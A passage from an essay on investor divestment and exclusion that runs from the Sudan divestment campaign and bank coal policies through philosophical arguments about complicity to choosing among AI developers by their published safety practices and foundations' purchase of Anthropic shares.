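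ABB changed its position the most. In April 2006 it told the campaigners that it had no activities in Darfur, had no operations as such anywhere in Sudan and paid no direct taxes there (ABB, 2006). Less than two years later it was one of the nine. Sudan was a tiny market for large engineering groups like ABB and Siemens, so giving it up cost them little.

The state oil companies had much more to lose, and they stayed in Sudan. In May 2008, Genocide Intervention Network's *Sudan Peer Performance Analysis* still listed PetroChina, its parent CNPC, India's ONGC and Malaysia's Petronas among the "Highest Offenders". The pension provider TIAA-CREF had refused to buy PetroChina shares when they were first sold in 2000, but later acquired some. It spent three years urging Asian oil companies to end their ties to Sudan or try to relieve the suffering there. By the end of 2009 it had given up on PetroChina,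 CNPC's Hong Kong subsidiary, Sinopec and ONGC, and had sold its shares in all four.

It kept Petronas, which had acknowledged its concerns and was willing to discuss them. Eleven years later, San Francisco's reviewers recommended restricting Petronas and left CNPC off their list. Both investors judged companies individually, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same two groups.

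### American investors sold, but why?

GAO tracked American holdings in six foreign companies in Sudan's oil industry. The value of these holdings fell from $14.4 billion in March 2007 to $5.9 billion in December 2009, although share prices ended the period about 7 per cent higher. American investors must therefore have sold around three-fifths of their shares.

Most of the fall came between March and September 2008, as the financial crisis deepened and investors sold shares of all kinds. But the six companies' share of Americans' foreign oil and gas holdings also fell from 3.4 to 2.3 per cent during 2008, which a general retreat from the stock market would not explain. The 37 investment advisers GAO consulted mostly gave ordinary business reasons for their trades. Only one investment company said it was considering a sale on social grounds.

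The states had a clearer motive, since their laws required them to sell. Even so, they moved most of their money without making the companies any offer. New Jersey accounted for about $2.2 billion of the $3.5 billion that states sold or froze. It had finished by May 2006, when the Task Force was just starting, and its law did not require it to write to the companies first.

A company that reformed could not count on a reward either. GAO compared three lists of companies with ties to Sudan, and only 15 of the more than 250 names appeared on all three. Two of the lists still included companies that, according to the third, had ended their business in Sudan. An investor relying on either of those two would have kept refusing to buy shares in companies that had done what the campaigners wanted.

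### The quarrel over PetroChina

PetroChina was the campaign's best-known target, and its investors disagreed about whether it had done anything wrong. Harvard had judged it too closely tied to its parent, CNPC, to keep. But when a shareholder of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, proposed in 2007 that Berkshire sell its stake, the company replied that a subsidiary cannot control its parent. It added that if CNPC left Sudan, the Sudanese government would probably get CNPC's assets cheaply.

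Berkshire's shareholders overwhelmingly rejected the proposal in May 2007. Later that year, Berkshire sold its whole PetroChina stake, which had cost $488 million, for about $4 billion. Buffett said he sold because the price was high. Fidelity, a large Boston fund manager that the campaign had also targeted, had sold most of its American-listed PetroChina shares early in 2007, also without citing Darfur.

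Campaigners could reasonably suspect that the bad publicity had made selling more attractive to both. But an oil executive who sees a shareholder take a huge profit and talk about the price learns nothing about what to change in Sudan. The following year, the campaigners reported that 37 companies linked to Sudan had trailed their peers by 46 percentage points in the first year of the comparison, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sudan divestment campaigns gain momentum*. Berkshire's profit fits awkwardly with that claim. If the claim was right, ordinary investors had a financial reason to sell, which makes it even harder to credit the sales to conscience.

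PetroChina had no trouble finding new shareholders. In November 2007, at the height of the divestment campaign, it sold about $9 billion of new shares in Shanghai, and their price nearly tripled on the first day of trading.

### Did the boycott work?

*When Does a Stock Boycott Work* (Ding, Parwada and colleagues, 2020) gives the most favourable account of the campaign. The economists examined institutional investors' trades in four emerging-market stocks that the campaign targeted between 2001 and 2012. When the campaign was more intense, fewer institutions owned the shares and the prices were lower. Investors from countries sympathetic to corporate social responsibility responded more strongly. The economists also read the companies' annual and social responsibility reports and found evidence that the campaign had affected their policies and their activities in Sudan.

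The result on prices is compatible with the rise GAO recorded, because the shares might have risen further without the campaign. But with only four stocks, it is hard to separate the campaign's effect from everything else that was moving oil shares in those years. Changing a social responsibility report also costs companies much less than changing where they drill.

Patey (2009), in *Against the Asian tide*, granted that the Sudan divestment campaign was having a growing impact in the United States but doubted that it was achieving much in Sudan. Oil was still flowing, thanks to China and three Asian national oil companies. Patey thought it paradoxical to put pressure on state-owned companies through the financial markets. He also blamed reluctant Western investors and a distracted American government for the campaign's limited effect.

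The two studies measured different things, and both could be right. Suppose a government owns 90 per cent of an oil company, as with PetroChina, and divestment lowers the share price by 5 per cent. The government's stake is worth less, but this matters to it only if it wants to sell shares or have the company issue new ones. It still appoints the managers, and it may value the oil more than the dividends. If all the other shareholders sold, only the remaining 10 per cent would change hands.

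### The company that took Talisman's place

Before Darfur, campaigners had pressed two partners in the Greater Nile project, a Sudanese oil venture. Talisman, a Canadian company with private shareholders, held a quarter of the project, and China's CNPC held 40 per cent. In January 2001 Reeves drew attention to the campaign against Chinese participation in case anyone thought Talisman was the only target, as he recorded in *Commentary on the Divestment Campaign by Far Eastern Economic Review* (Reeves, 2004).

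The two partners faced similar criticism over the same wells, but only Talisman left, selling its stake to India's ONGC in 2003. Petronas and ONGC also bought out Lundin and OMV in another part of Sudan. The campaign had shifted ownership of the oil business to companies less exposed to shareholder pressure.

The change of owner could also make things worse for people nearby. A company that had left Sudan told GAO that the buyer of its stake refused to sign the contract until the seller removed a clause about continuing its humanitarian programmes. The seller had also arranged with the government to monitor flights from its airstrip, which the army had allegedly used in the war against the south, but could no longer do so after it left. GAO did not name the company, but the details fit Talisman. The companies that agreed to talk to GAO were all Western and had an interest in portraying themselves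 as better than their successors, though the buyer's insistence on deleting the clause is fairly specific evidence.

Of 29 state fund managers who had divested or planned to, only five were moderately or very concerned that a company with worse practices might replace the one targeted. Seventeen were that concerned about breaching their duty to pensioners. Some advocacy groups, however, moved from divestment towards engagement, and asked companies to pay for schools, hospitals and small loans in Sudan.

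### Did it help people in Darfur?

For divestment to protect anyone in Darfur, a company's departure or protest had to hurt the government, and the government had to respond by restraining its forces. Most of the companies that left or protested had little leverage over it. If ABB was right that it paid Khartoum no direct taxes, its departure did not reduce the government's tax revenue. The oil companies that did provide the government with money stayed in Sudan.

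Most of the killing took place in 2003 and 2004, before the first state divestment laws, so the later decline in violence is not evidence that the laws worked. Timing also weakens the Task Force's claim that departing oil companies had helped bring Khartoum to peace talks with the south, because the two sides signed their first important agreement in July 2002, three months before Talisman announced its sale.

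Khartoum eventually lost most of its oil in 2011, when South Sudan became independent and took about three-quarters of the country's production with it, far more than any divestment campaign could have hoped to cut off. Fighting in Darfur continued. Khartoum had found some other income by then, notably from gold, so this isn't a clean test, but it counts against the idea that the army would stop fighting when the oil money ran short.

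The best argument for the campaign is that it may have helped change China's policy. In 2007 China appointed a special envoy for Darfur and pressed Khartoum to admit the joint UN and African Union force, which took over at the start of 2008. Divestment campaigners had helped make China's oil business in Sudan notorious. But other activists were calling the 2008 Beijing Games the "Genocide Olympics", and that probably worried China's leaders more than divestment by American pension funds.

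### Banks and coal

Coal companies have had more trouble replacing their banks than PetroChina had replacing its shareholders. In 2020 the finance director of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, described its banking relationships as strong. By 2023 he said that coal producers found it increasingly difficult to attract outside money. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, quote him and measure how far other coal companies had the same experience.

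Green and Vallee began with the companies on Urgewald's Global Coal Exit List and matched 486 of them to about 7,000 loans and 13,000 bonds from 2005 to 2021. They also collected 126 policy statements on coal from 82 banks. Because some policies prohibit very little, they scored each one from 0 to 1 according to how many of a standard set of coal deals it ruled out. Barclays scored 0.93, while MUFG, a Japanese bank that refused only new coal power plants and mountaintop removal projects, scored 0.14.

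A coal company's exposure depends on which banks it was using between 2009 and 2013, before any of them had such a policy. Suppose one miner raised 80 per cent of its debt through a bank that later scored 0.9 and the rest through a bank that scored 0.1. Its exposure would be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A rival that used the same banks in the opposite proportions would have an exposure of 0.26. Green and Vallee compared companies of similar size in the same country, which faced much the same fuel prices, demand and regulation. If the more exposed company then borrowed less, its banks were the most likely reason.

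An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, roughly a typical difference between companies, reduced annual borrowing by about 20 per cent. The effect was stronger for small companies, miners and businesses that did little besides coal. Exposed companies did not detectably find new lenders or sell more shares to make up the difference. Some of their existing banks may have taken a larger part of each deal, but the data on how deals were divided among banks are poor.

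Power stations closed sooner as well. After 2015, a plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed to the policies was 41 per cent more likely to close in a given year. If two plants in every hundred would normally close in a year, nearly three would close at the higher rate. Before 2015, when the policies were not yet binding, exposure did not predict closures.

The main doubt about results like these is whether the exposed companies were declining anyway. Green and Vallee looked for such a decline in the years before the policies and did not find it. They also found that when a company borrowed from several banks in the same year, the banks with strict policies provided less of the money, which falling demand for loans would not explain.

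These results can be reconciled with Berk and van Binsbergen's tiny estimate for share sales. The banks that adopted coal policies had been providing 60 per cent of the industry's debt, while the investors who shunned the shares held only about 2 per cent of wealth. Banks are also harder to replace than shareholders because they know their borrowers well. But another study found that when American authorities pressed only a few banks to drop certain clients, the borrowers replaced the money completely.

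The effect on the climate was modest. In their 2024 working paper, Green and Vallee estimated that bank policies had prevented one gigatonne of emissions, without subtracting the emissions from whatever replaced the coal power. They lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigatonnes in the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025. Burning coal releases roughly 15 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the saving over about seven years was less than 1 per cent of coal's emissions, and world coal production was still growing.

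The data end in 2021, before Bank of America and Bank of Montreal dropped their restrictions. Some owners may have closed plants because they expected credit to keep getting scarcer. When a bank reverses its policy, every borrower has less reason to expect that.

### What a public announcement does

Divestment may also affect companies whose shares nobody sells. *Voice Through Divestment*, by Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, argues that fossil fuel pledges change what the public and other investors think of an industry. It found that pledges shared widely on social media lowered the share prices of high-carbon companies generally.

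Ireland's parliament passed a law in 2018 requiring the state investment fund to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies. According to a research summary by the Kellogg School of Management, shares in American fossil fuel companies fell significantly in the week the news went viral, although the fund sold only a small number of shares and did so a month later. Shares in cement companies and airlines also fell, though Ireland was not divesting from either.

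Companies that had won praise for their transition plans escaped the fall, which suggests that other investors still distinguished between companies even though Ireland had excluded the whole industry. If that pattern is common, whole-industry exclusion may give managers some incentive to reform, contrary to the model by Edmans and colleagues, because other investors can reward a company for reforming even if the excluding investor never will. But a price change over one week does not show that any manager responded.

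### Sorting oil companies one by one

In February 2022, PFZW, the pension fund for Dutch health and care workers, announced that it would stop investing in fossil energy companies unless they were in line with the Paris Agreement. It spent two years pressing oil and gas companies for transition plans it could verify. It then sold its stakes in 310 companies, worth €2.8 billion in total, and kept its stakes in only a handful, according to Argus Media's *Dutch fund divests from almost all fossil energy firms*.

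In 2018 the General Synod, the Church of England's legislature, decided that by 2023 the church should divest from any fossil fuel company that was not on course to meet the Paris goals. The Transition Pathway Initiative, which the church had helped to found, gave it a way to measure this. The Church Commissioners, who manage the church's endowment, excluded 20 oil and gas companies in 2021. In June 2023 the Commissioners and the church's pensions board said they would exclude the remaining large producers, including Shell, BP and ExxonMobil, because none of them had met the standard.

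Both investors set a test, gave companies time to meet it and sold their shares in those that failed. This worked for sorting companies but mostly failed to change them, and PFZW's figures help to explain why. Its holdings averaged about €9 million a company, less than 0.05 per cent of an oil company worth €20 billion. The stakes that swayed a manager in the model by Edmans and colleagues were hundreds of times larger. PFZW could offer publicity, meetings and votes, but its stakes were too small to matter financially.

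Aligning with the Paris goals was also a large demand to make of oil companies, because it meant planning to sell much less oil. Siemens could satisfy the Sudan campaigners by giving up a minor market. The timing was also bad, since oil prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In 2023, both BP and Shell retreated from plans to cut production.

A strict condition will therefore tend to exclude nearly the whole industry when the harm comes from the companies' main product. In 2022, PFZW could have excluded the industry outright and reached almost the same portfolio without two years of meetings. The meetings left it with a few companies it was willing to own and a better answer to anyone who accused it of condemning companies without hearing them. It could have kept more companies by accepting weaker plans, but then it would have been rewarding promises like the coal plant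 closing dates that owners meet by selling the plant.

### When a threat to sell works

It is hard to tell what a threat to sell achieves, because investors usually make one for reasons connected with the company's conduct. Saint-Jean (2025), in *Exit or Voice*, avoided this problem by studying shareholders who lost their influence for unrelated reasons. When a mutual fund's clients withdraw a lot of money, the fund has to sell shares however the companies have behaved.

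Saint-Jean classified nearly 2,000 American funds between 2013 and 2020. He called a fund an "exit" fund if it favoured companies with good social ratings more than their finances would explain, since it might sell its shares in a company whose rating fell. He called a fund a "voice" fund if it supported more than 85 per cent of the social-issue shareholder proposals that management opposed. He measured companies' conduct mainly through news reports of recent misbehaviour, such as discrimination, fraud or mistreating employees.

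When withdrawals forced voice funds to sell 1 per cent of a company's shares, the chance of such a report in the following year rose by almost 30 per cent. On average, forced sales by exit funds made no difference. The threat of exit did influence companies whose chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price, but even there it had less effect than voting.

Saint-Jean ran a second test using losses at the French bank Natixis, which in 2018 lost more than $300 million on bets on the South Korean stock market and cut its holdings of American equity funds by almost half. Misconduct later increased at companies whose voice funds had relied on Natixis's money, if all the directors stood for election together. Voting had less influence at companies where directors serve overlapping three-year terms, because shareholders can remove only some of them in any one year.

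This agrees with the prediction that short-sighted managers are the easiest to influence through the share price. It also helps explain ONGC's indifference to CalPERS, because the Indian government controlled the company and its executives' careers depended more on ministers than on the share price. But if voting restrains companies, an investor like PFZW that has been voting may make a company behave worse by carrying out a threat to sell.

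However, Saint-Jean studied social conduct and left out environmental conduct, partly because funds that divest for environmental reasons generally drop whole industries. Discouraging a company from discriminating against its staff is much easier than persuading it to produce less oil.

### Why the two rules are hard to compare

No campaign has tested targeted divestment and whole-industry exclusion on the same industry under similar conditions. In the Sudan campaign, investors applied narrow and broad rules to the same companies at the same time. When Siemens announced that it would leave Sudan, it faced broad divestment laws in Illinois and Oregon as well as the Task Force's narrower approach. It may have been responding to either of these or to something else.

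The bank policies on coal only partly excluded the industry. Many banned loans for new mines and plants but let companies with little coal revenue keep borrowing. Barclays set a limit of 50 per cent of revenue from coal starting in 2020, falling to 30 per cent in 2025 and 10 per cent in 2030. A power company could therefore keep borrowing by moving into other kinds of energy, much as it could keep its investors under conditional holding. Green and Vallee found that borrowing fell mainly among miners, and thought that power companies could still raise money to move away from coal. Some of the plant closures may have happened because the policies let owners keep borrowing if they made that move.

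Mountaintop removal offers the closest thing to a direct comparison, because some banks' earlier policies excluded only that practice from financing. A 2023 study by Haushalter and colleagues, discussed by Green and Vallee, found no evidence that these banks reduced their lending to the companies involved. Green and Vallee attribute this to banks not complying with their own policies, and a broad rule would also have failed if banks had ignored it. A narrow rule of this kind is also easy to evade, because a mining company can borrow for general purposes and spend the money on blasting.

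## Whether the wrong lies in a firm's conduct or in its business

When Siemens agreed to leave Sudan in 2007, it went on selling trains and turbines almost everywhere else. Campaigners had objected to its business in Sudan, which it could end while remaining the same kind of company. A tobacco company can stop advertising to teenagers and print bigger warnings, but it can't answer an objection to selling tobacco without leaving the tobacco business.

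Harvard sold its tobacco shares because of the product. Its president, Derek Bok, explained in 1990 that the university wanted no ties to companies whose products put people at "substantial and unjustifiable risk" (quoted in *Divestment from Fossil Fuel Companies*, an essay in favour of divestment). Before selling, Harvard wrote to the companies about the ethics of selling tobacco and about World Health Organization guidelines, according to Sachs and Sachs (2015), writing for Project Syndicate. The companies either did not respond or disputed the evidence linking smoking to disease. Their attitude can only have made the decision easier, but Bok's reason would have applied equally to a company that cooperated and followed every guideline.

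The philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), distinguishes rules that define a practice from rules that guide the people engaged in it. A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but a player who rejects the rules that define the game is not. She applies the distinction to people's professional roles, but it works for companies too. A wrong in a company's conduct is like a foul, because the company can stop it and stay in the same business. If the wrong lies in the business itself, the company can end it only by leaving that business.

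Some companies leave their industry. In 2017 Denmark's DONG Energy sold its oil and gas fields to the chemicals group Ineos, renamed itself Ørsted and concentrated on wind farms. The sale transferred ownership of the fields from DONG's shareholders to Ineos.

### An oil company with a transition plan

Suppose the pension fund with the five coal companies also owns shares in F, an oil company. F produces a million barrels a day and plans to cut that to 700,000 by 2035. It puts 30 per cent of its investment budget into wind and solar power and the rest into oil, including new fields. It has never bribed an official or lobbied against a carbon tax. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so F's oil releases about 157 million tonnes a year now and would release about 110 million in 2035.

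F can't stop selling oil this year and survive, so in the short run it resembles the tobacco company. Over 25 years it might change its business as DONG did, so its long-term plans look more like conduct that an investor can judge. Fossil fuel campaigners have tended to treat oil both ways. Richardson describes them as hoping that companies will either change their ways or go out of business.

Sachs and Sachs wanted universities to question each oil, gas and coal company before deciding whether to sell its shares. Universities would ask whether the company had publicly accepted the goal of limiting warming to 2°C and the emission limits needed to meet it, and whether it would leave certain business groups. F could say yes to both and still pump as much oil next year as it did this year. These questions can expose a company that is obstructing climate policy, but they don't address its oil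 production.

### The argument for judging each company

The case for treating F separately from its rivals can be set out in four steps:

1. A company deserves blame only for harm that it does and could avoid.
2. Companies in the same industry differ in how much avoidable harm they do.
3. An investor who treats them all alike is unfair to the better ones and gives none of them a reason to improve.
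4. The investor should therefore judge each company by what it does.

This works well for A, the coal company that poisons the river. B and C mine coal without poisoning anyone's drinking water, which is good evidence that A could do the same.

It is less clear what F could avoid. Its managers chose the oil business, and they could produce less, close fields early or return the money to shareholders, though they might say that an oil company has to sell oil. Avoiding the harm would be expensive and might put F out of business, but the harm would still be avoidable. Judged on its own, then, F still has to answer for its 157 million tonnes, except for any part it can justify. An investor who judges companies one at a time may therefore end up condemning all of them.

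The appeal to fairness is also weaker than it sounds. No company has a right to a pension fund's money, so excluding one doesn't wrong it the way a court wrongs a defendant by convicting him of someone else's crime. It would be unfair for a fund to announce that D, the coal company with closing dates for its pits, poisons rivers, but a fund that announces only that it doesn't own coal companies has said nothing false about D. The remaining claim, about incentives, depends on whether managers respond to what investors offer, and the evidence on that is mixed.

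### The argument for excluding them all

Supporters of whole-industry exclusion can argue as follows:

1. It is wrong to add to a serious harm without a good enough justification.
2. Every company in the industry adds to the harm through its normal business.
3. Doing less harm than one's rivals is not a justification.
4. Every company in the industry is therefore acting wrongly, including the best.
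5. An investor should not take part in a business that acts wrongly, and so should hold none of them.

The claim about rivals is hard to dispute. A factory that discharges half as much lead into a lake as each of its four rivals is still poisoning the lake.

The argument is strong for tobacco, if one agrees with Bok that the risk is unjustifiable. It is harder to make for oil, because some of the harm may be justified. The committee that advised the University of Toronto pointed to hospitals that need diesel for their generators, and some of F's oil presumably goes to such places. Campaigners can fairly answer that F sells to anyone who pays, and that every oil company would use the same excuse for all its output. But if the world may still burn some oil, the wrong must lie in producing too much of it, and a company that produced no more than its share would do no wrong. Somebody then has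 to decide how much oil each company may produce.

### Better than its rivals, or good enough

An investor can measure a company against its peers (a comparative standard) or against a fixed level (an absolute standard). Suppose the five companies in an oil industry plan to cut production by 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent by 2035, and a climate target requires a cut of 50 per cent. A fund that holds the best two companies in the industry buys those planning cuts of 20 and 30 per cent, while a fund that insists on 50 per cent buys none of the five.

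Now suppose all five firms revise their plans and propose cuts of 50, 55, 60, 70 and 80 per cent. The fund with the comparative standard still buys two and rejects three that meet the target, while the other fund can buy all five.

A best-in-class rule always clears at least one company, because any group has a best member or several tied for best. Applied to five oil companies, it would clear at least one even if the business of producing oil were itself wrong. The rule sets how many companies qualify, so their behaviour affects only which ones do.

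Comparative standards do have a practical advantage because the competition never ends. Under an absolute standard, F might decide the 50 per cent requirement was hopeless and drop its plan, while a company planning 80 per cent could relax to 50. An investor can get some of the benefits of both by using an absolute standard to decide which companies it may hold and a ranking to decide how much of each to buy. But few companies may be left to rank, as the Dutch pension fund PFZW found when only a handful of oil and gas companies passed its Paris test.

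The point about the lake defeats a best-in-class rule, but it doesn't apply to an investor who judges every company against a fixed level. That investor may own exactly the same shares as one who excludes the industry because they believe no company in it could pass. But the first investor leaves those companies out only because none has passed. F, which plans a 30 per cent cut, fails the test in the example but could pass it later, so excluding F permanently is harder to justify than excluding a cigarette maker.

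The fixed level still needs a justification. A carbon budget limits what the whole world can burn, but there is no agreed way to divide it among oil companies. F could argue that 30 per cent is its fair share of the cut because its oil is cheap to produce and richer companies should go first. An investor who rejects this argument needs a reason from outside physics.

### What a shareholder takes part in

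Even if F is acting wrongly, its shareholders might not be. That depends on what makes someone complicit, which philosophers disagree about.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity in their 2017 précis, *On complicity and compromise*, as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. Complicity comes in degrees, depending for instance on how close the contribution was to the wrong and how easily one could reverse it. How much blame it deserves also depends, under the formula in their book, on how bad the main wrong is and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purposes.

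This suits an investor who wants to sort companies. If the fund owns equal stakes in A and D, and A's wrong is worse, the fund has more to answer for in A and should sell it first. Further down the ranking, the fund's part in a company's wrong may be so slight that other considerations outweigh it. Carolina Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* challenges the assumption that causal contributions can be larger or smaller. The paper concerns the ethics of war, where some theorists hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. If Sartorio is right, an investor can't literally cause less of one company's harm than of another's, though one company's harm can still be worse.

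A bigger problem for the causal view is that an ordinary shareholder may contribute almost nothing. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, discusses the same problem for shoppers. In one example, Carla buys a dress made by enslaved children from a chain that sells a million such dresses a year and would reconsider only if sales fell below 10,000, so her purchase makes no difference. Katz argues that Carla still contributes, as a voter does when a measure needs three votes and gets four. No single vote was necessary, but it would be odd to say that none of the four voters helped to pass it. Katz admits that contributions like Carla's are tiny, and concludes that complicity can't show that buying from such companies is usually wrong, all things considered.

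The fund's position differs from Carla's because her money goes to the retailer, while the money paid for F's existing shares goes to another investor. Apart from a tiny effect on the share price, the fund contributes only its vote. If it helps re-elect the directors who approved F's new oil fields, its position is much like that of one of Katz's four voters, but not if it votes against them. On a causal view, therefore, a shareholder who opposes the management may be less to blame than one who never votes, and selling is only one way to withdraw support.

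The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz disagrees. His Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes, holds people accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, whether or not they make any difference. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where the result would have been the same with one fewer airman. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a commentary on Kutz's book, still finds that the crews had a deep moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa did not have.

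Katz thinks this fits shoppers badly, because Carla wants a dress and doesn't share the retailer's aim of making a profit. The objection is weaker for a shareholder, who does want the company to make a profit. On Kutz's view, the fund can't excuse itself by saying that its stake is small or that somebody else would buy it. The same thought matters in *Human rights investment filters* (Nystuen, Follesdal and Mestad 2011), which defends screening out companies that contribute to human rights violations and considers the case where selling changes nothing at the company.

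A participation view gives some support to excluding the whole industry. D's shareholders take part in mining coal this year just as B's do, whatever D has promised about closing its pits. But B and A are competitors with no common project, so owning B doesn't involve the fund in A's poisoning of the river. Anyone arguing that the fund should sell both A and B must first show that mining coal is wrong in itself, and Kutz's principle can't establish that.

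With F, much depends on how one describes the project. The fund may say it is investing in the transition to clean energy. Pauer-Studer warns against letting people choose their own description, since those open to blame will choose a favourable one. Kutz's example is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose laboratory is funded by the US Defense Department and whose work will probably be used in weapons. He thinks she can't sincerely believe that she only works in the lab. Pauer-Studer replies that some people can sincerely believe such things, and asks instead whether the description is coherent given what the institution does. F spends 70 per cent of its investment budget on oil, so the fund's description fits less than a third of that budget. It would be more convincing if F had stopped opening new fields.

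### Which duty the investor is trying to meet

In *The Morality of Divestment*, Moss (2017) finds the moral case for selling fossil fuel shares strong, but thinks its conclusions depend a good deal on the argument used. He distinguishes arguments based on a positive duty to help prevent dangerous climate change from those based on a negative duty not to cause harm.

The two duties can favour different rules. An investor with only the positive duty should do whatever prevents the most warming, which could mean keeping the shares if F would cut production faster with the fund as a shareholder. The negative duty is less flexible, because preventing harm elsewhere doesn't normally excuse causing it. But if owning the shares causes no harm, the negative duty gives the investor no reason to sell, and the case for selling has to rely on something like Kutz's view.

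Moss notes that critics also call divestment inconsistent. A university that sells its gas shares may well still heat its lecture halls with gas. On a causal view this is a serious objection, because paying the heating bill sends money towards the gas producer and buying existing shares does not. On a participation view owning the shares is worse than using the gas, because the university holds the shares for profit and uses the gas for warmth. A university that sells its shares but keeps heating with gas can also say that it needs the heat, but it should not base its case for selling on causal contribution alone.

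### Does holding the best company endorse it?

Campaigners for exclusion object that a fund which keeps D signals that D's coal is acceptable. This objection applies more to conditional holding than to owning the whole market. No one takes an index fund to endorse each of the thousands of companies it holds, but a fund that publicly sells A, B and C and keeps D has made a choice, which D can advertise in its annual report.

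The fund can limit the damage by saying exactly what D did to stay. It can state that D has the earliest closing dates of the four coal miners without commending coal. Calling D "sustainable" because it beat three worse companies, however, implies praise that D may not have earned. If D has met a sound absolute standard, it has earned that praise, so the objection is mainly to comparative standards with flattering labels. Still, most people will see the headline and not the criteria. An investor who hopes to stigmatise coal has more reason to worry about that than one who only wants to avoid taking part in a wrong.

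### Does exclusion abandon a lesser evil?

The opposite complaint is that an investor who sells everything gives up its stake in companies that do some good. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, allow that contributing to a wrong is itself wrong but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. One of their cases is the aid organisations that worked in Rwandan refugee camps in 1994. Those responsible for the genocide controlled the camps, so helping the refugees also meant helping the killers. A review of the book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust.

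Schindler protected people through his factory, so he could not have protected them in the same way without it. The fund's shares in F are rarely so important, because F will build its wind farms whoever owns it, and the fund could buy shares in a wind company instead. The fund would have a better case for keeping them if its vote might decide whether F opens a new field.

People who press this objection often confuse the company's departure with the investor's. When La Mancha's critics considered whether it should leave Sudan, the prospect that its gold mine would pass to the government was a good reason for the company to stay, but not for any particular fund to invest in it. Likewise, if the fund sells its holding in F, hospitals can still buy F's diesel. Moss lists among the standard objections that divestment is useless and that it is harmful, but critics can't press both very hard at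 once, because a sale that hardly affects the company hardly deprives anyone of energy.

Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity because they want people to notice early that they have "a case to answer". A fund that stays invested in F as a lesser evil should therefore be able to say what good it expects from staying, and by what date it would admit that the good had not happened.

### Is an industry's boundary as arbitrary as a list?

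An opponent of exclusion can argue that it only replaces one arbitrary line with another. E, the machinery maker that gets 12 per cent of its revenue from coal, counts as part of the coal industry under some thresholds but not others. Moss writes of companies that produce or heavily use fossil fuels, which could include airlines and cement makers.

This shows that some cases are borderline, but B is a coal company on any sensible definition and a bakery is not. Choosing a threshold of 10 per cent rather than 15 determines whether E is excluded but makes no difference to B. An industry boundary is also easier to apply than a list of offenders, though it will sometimes exclude a company like D that an investigation might have spared.

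The boundary matters even more to an investor who wants the best companies in each class. F ranks first among the five oil companies, but with the same oil fields and the same plan it would rank near the bottom of a class of energy companies that included wind and solar developers. An investor who excludes companies would gain or lose only a few like E if the boundary moved slightly. A single emissions limit for all companies would avoid the problem, but it would make little sense to hold a bank and an oil producer to the same number. Raters such as the Transition Pathway Initiative therefore set a separate standard for each industry, so someone has to decide which industry F is in.

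## Choosing among AI developers by their safety practice

*The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) reports that sustainable investors were asking whether to own AI companies at all and, if so, which ones. Choosing among the companies makes sense only if they differ in ways that matter, and on paper they do. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covers nine leading developers. Five have published a framework for managing severe risks, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a policy for employees who report dangers. The index also counts research publications since 2023 on preventing extreme harm from AI. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and Alibaba four, while the other four companies had none.

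Differences in safety practice among developers make targeting more promising for AI than for coal. A miner can't remove the carbon from its coal, but an AI developer can let outsiders test a model before release, publish the results, protect whistleblowers and still sell the model. Some developers already do these things, which is good evidence that their rivals could. These steps cost little compared with leaving the business, so a manager might take them for a modest reward. If investors pay more for the shares of developers that take them, the others have a reason to follow.

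Some investors also expect safety to be profitable. Fortune (2026) spoke to one who had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while he was raising money in 2023. The investor believed that large language models would succeed only if they were trustworthy. If customers agree, investors can choose the more careful developer without giving up returns.

### The foundations that bought Anthropic shares

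Three American foundations chose to invest in Anthropic in 2024. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment arm of eBay's founder and his wife, had asked to join one of the company's funding rounds but was too late. Then the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX put nearly 30 million Anthropic shares up for sale. Omidyar's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, called other foundations, and the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation joined Omidyar in buying shares.

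Published figures for their stake differ. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, written soon after the sale, reported that Ford committed $5 million, Omidyar $1.5 million and Nathan Cummings $1 million, or $7.5 million in all, for just under 250,000 shares. Two years later, the same news site's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* put the combined stake at $5 million. The earlier figure is right, because FTX's estate received $884 million for nearly 30 million shares, or about $30 each, and 250,000 shares at that price cost $7.5 million. The lower figure probably counts only Ford's part. Omidyar Network (2024) also announced a purchase of just under 50,000 shares, in a sentence that could be read as covering all three foundations, but at $30 a share that comes to $1.5 million, which is Omidyar's part alone.

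Omidyar said it invested in Anthropic because of the company's transparency, safety and unusual governance. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic selects some of the company's directors, and will eventually select most of them. Omidyar hoped that shareholders who shared the company's mission would help protect it.

The purchase was a weak reward for safety, though. The money went to FTX's estate, not Anthropic, and was less than 1 per cent of the sale. The foundations also got no special rights. A couple of other foundations had turned Kubzansky down, asking why a company with so much money needed theirs.

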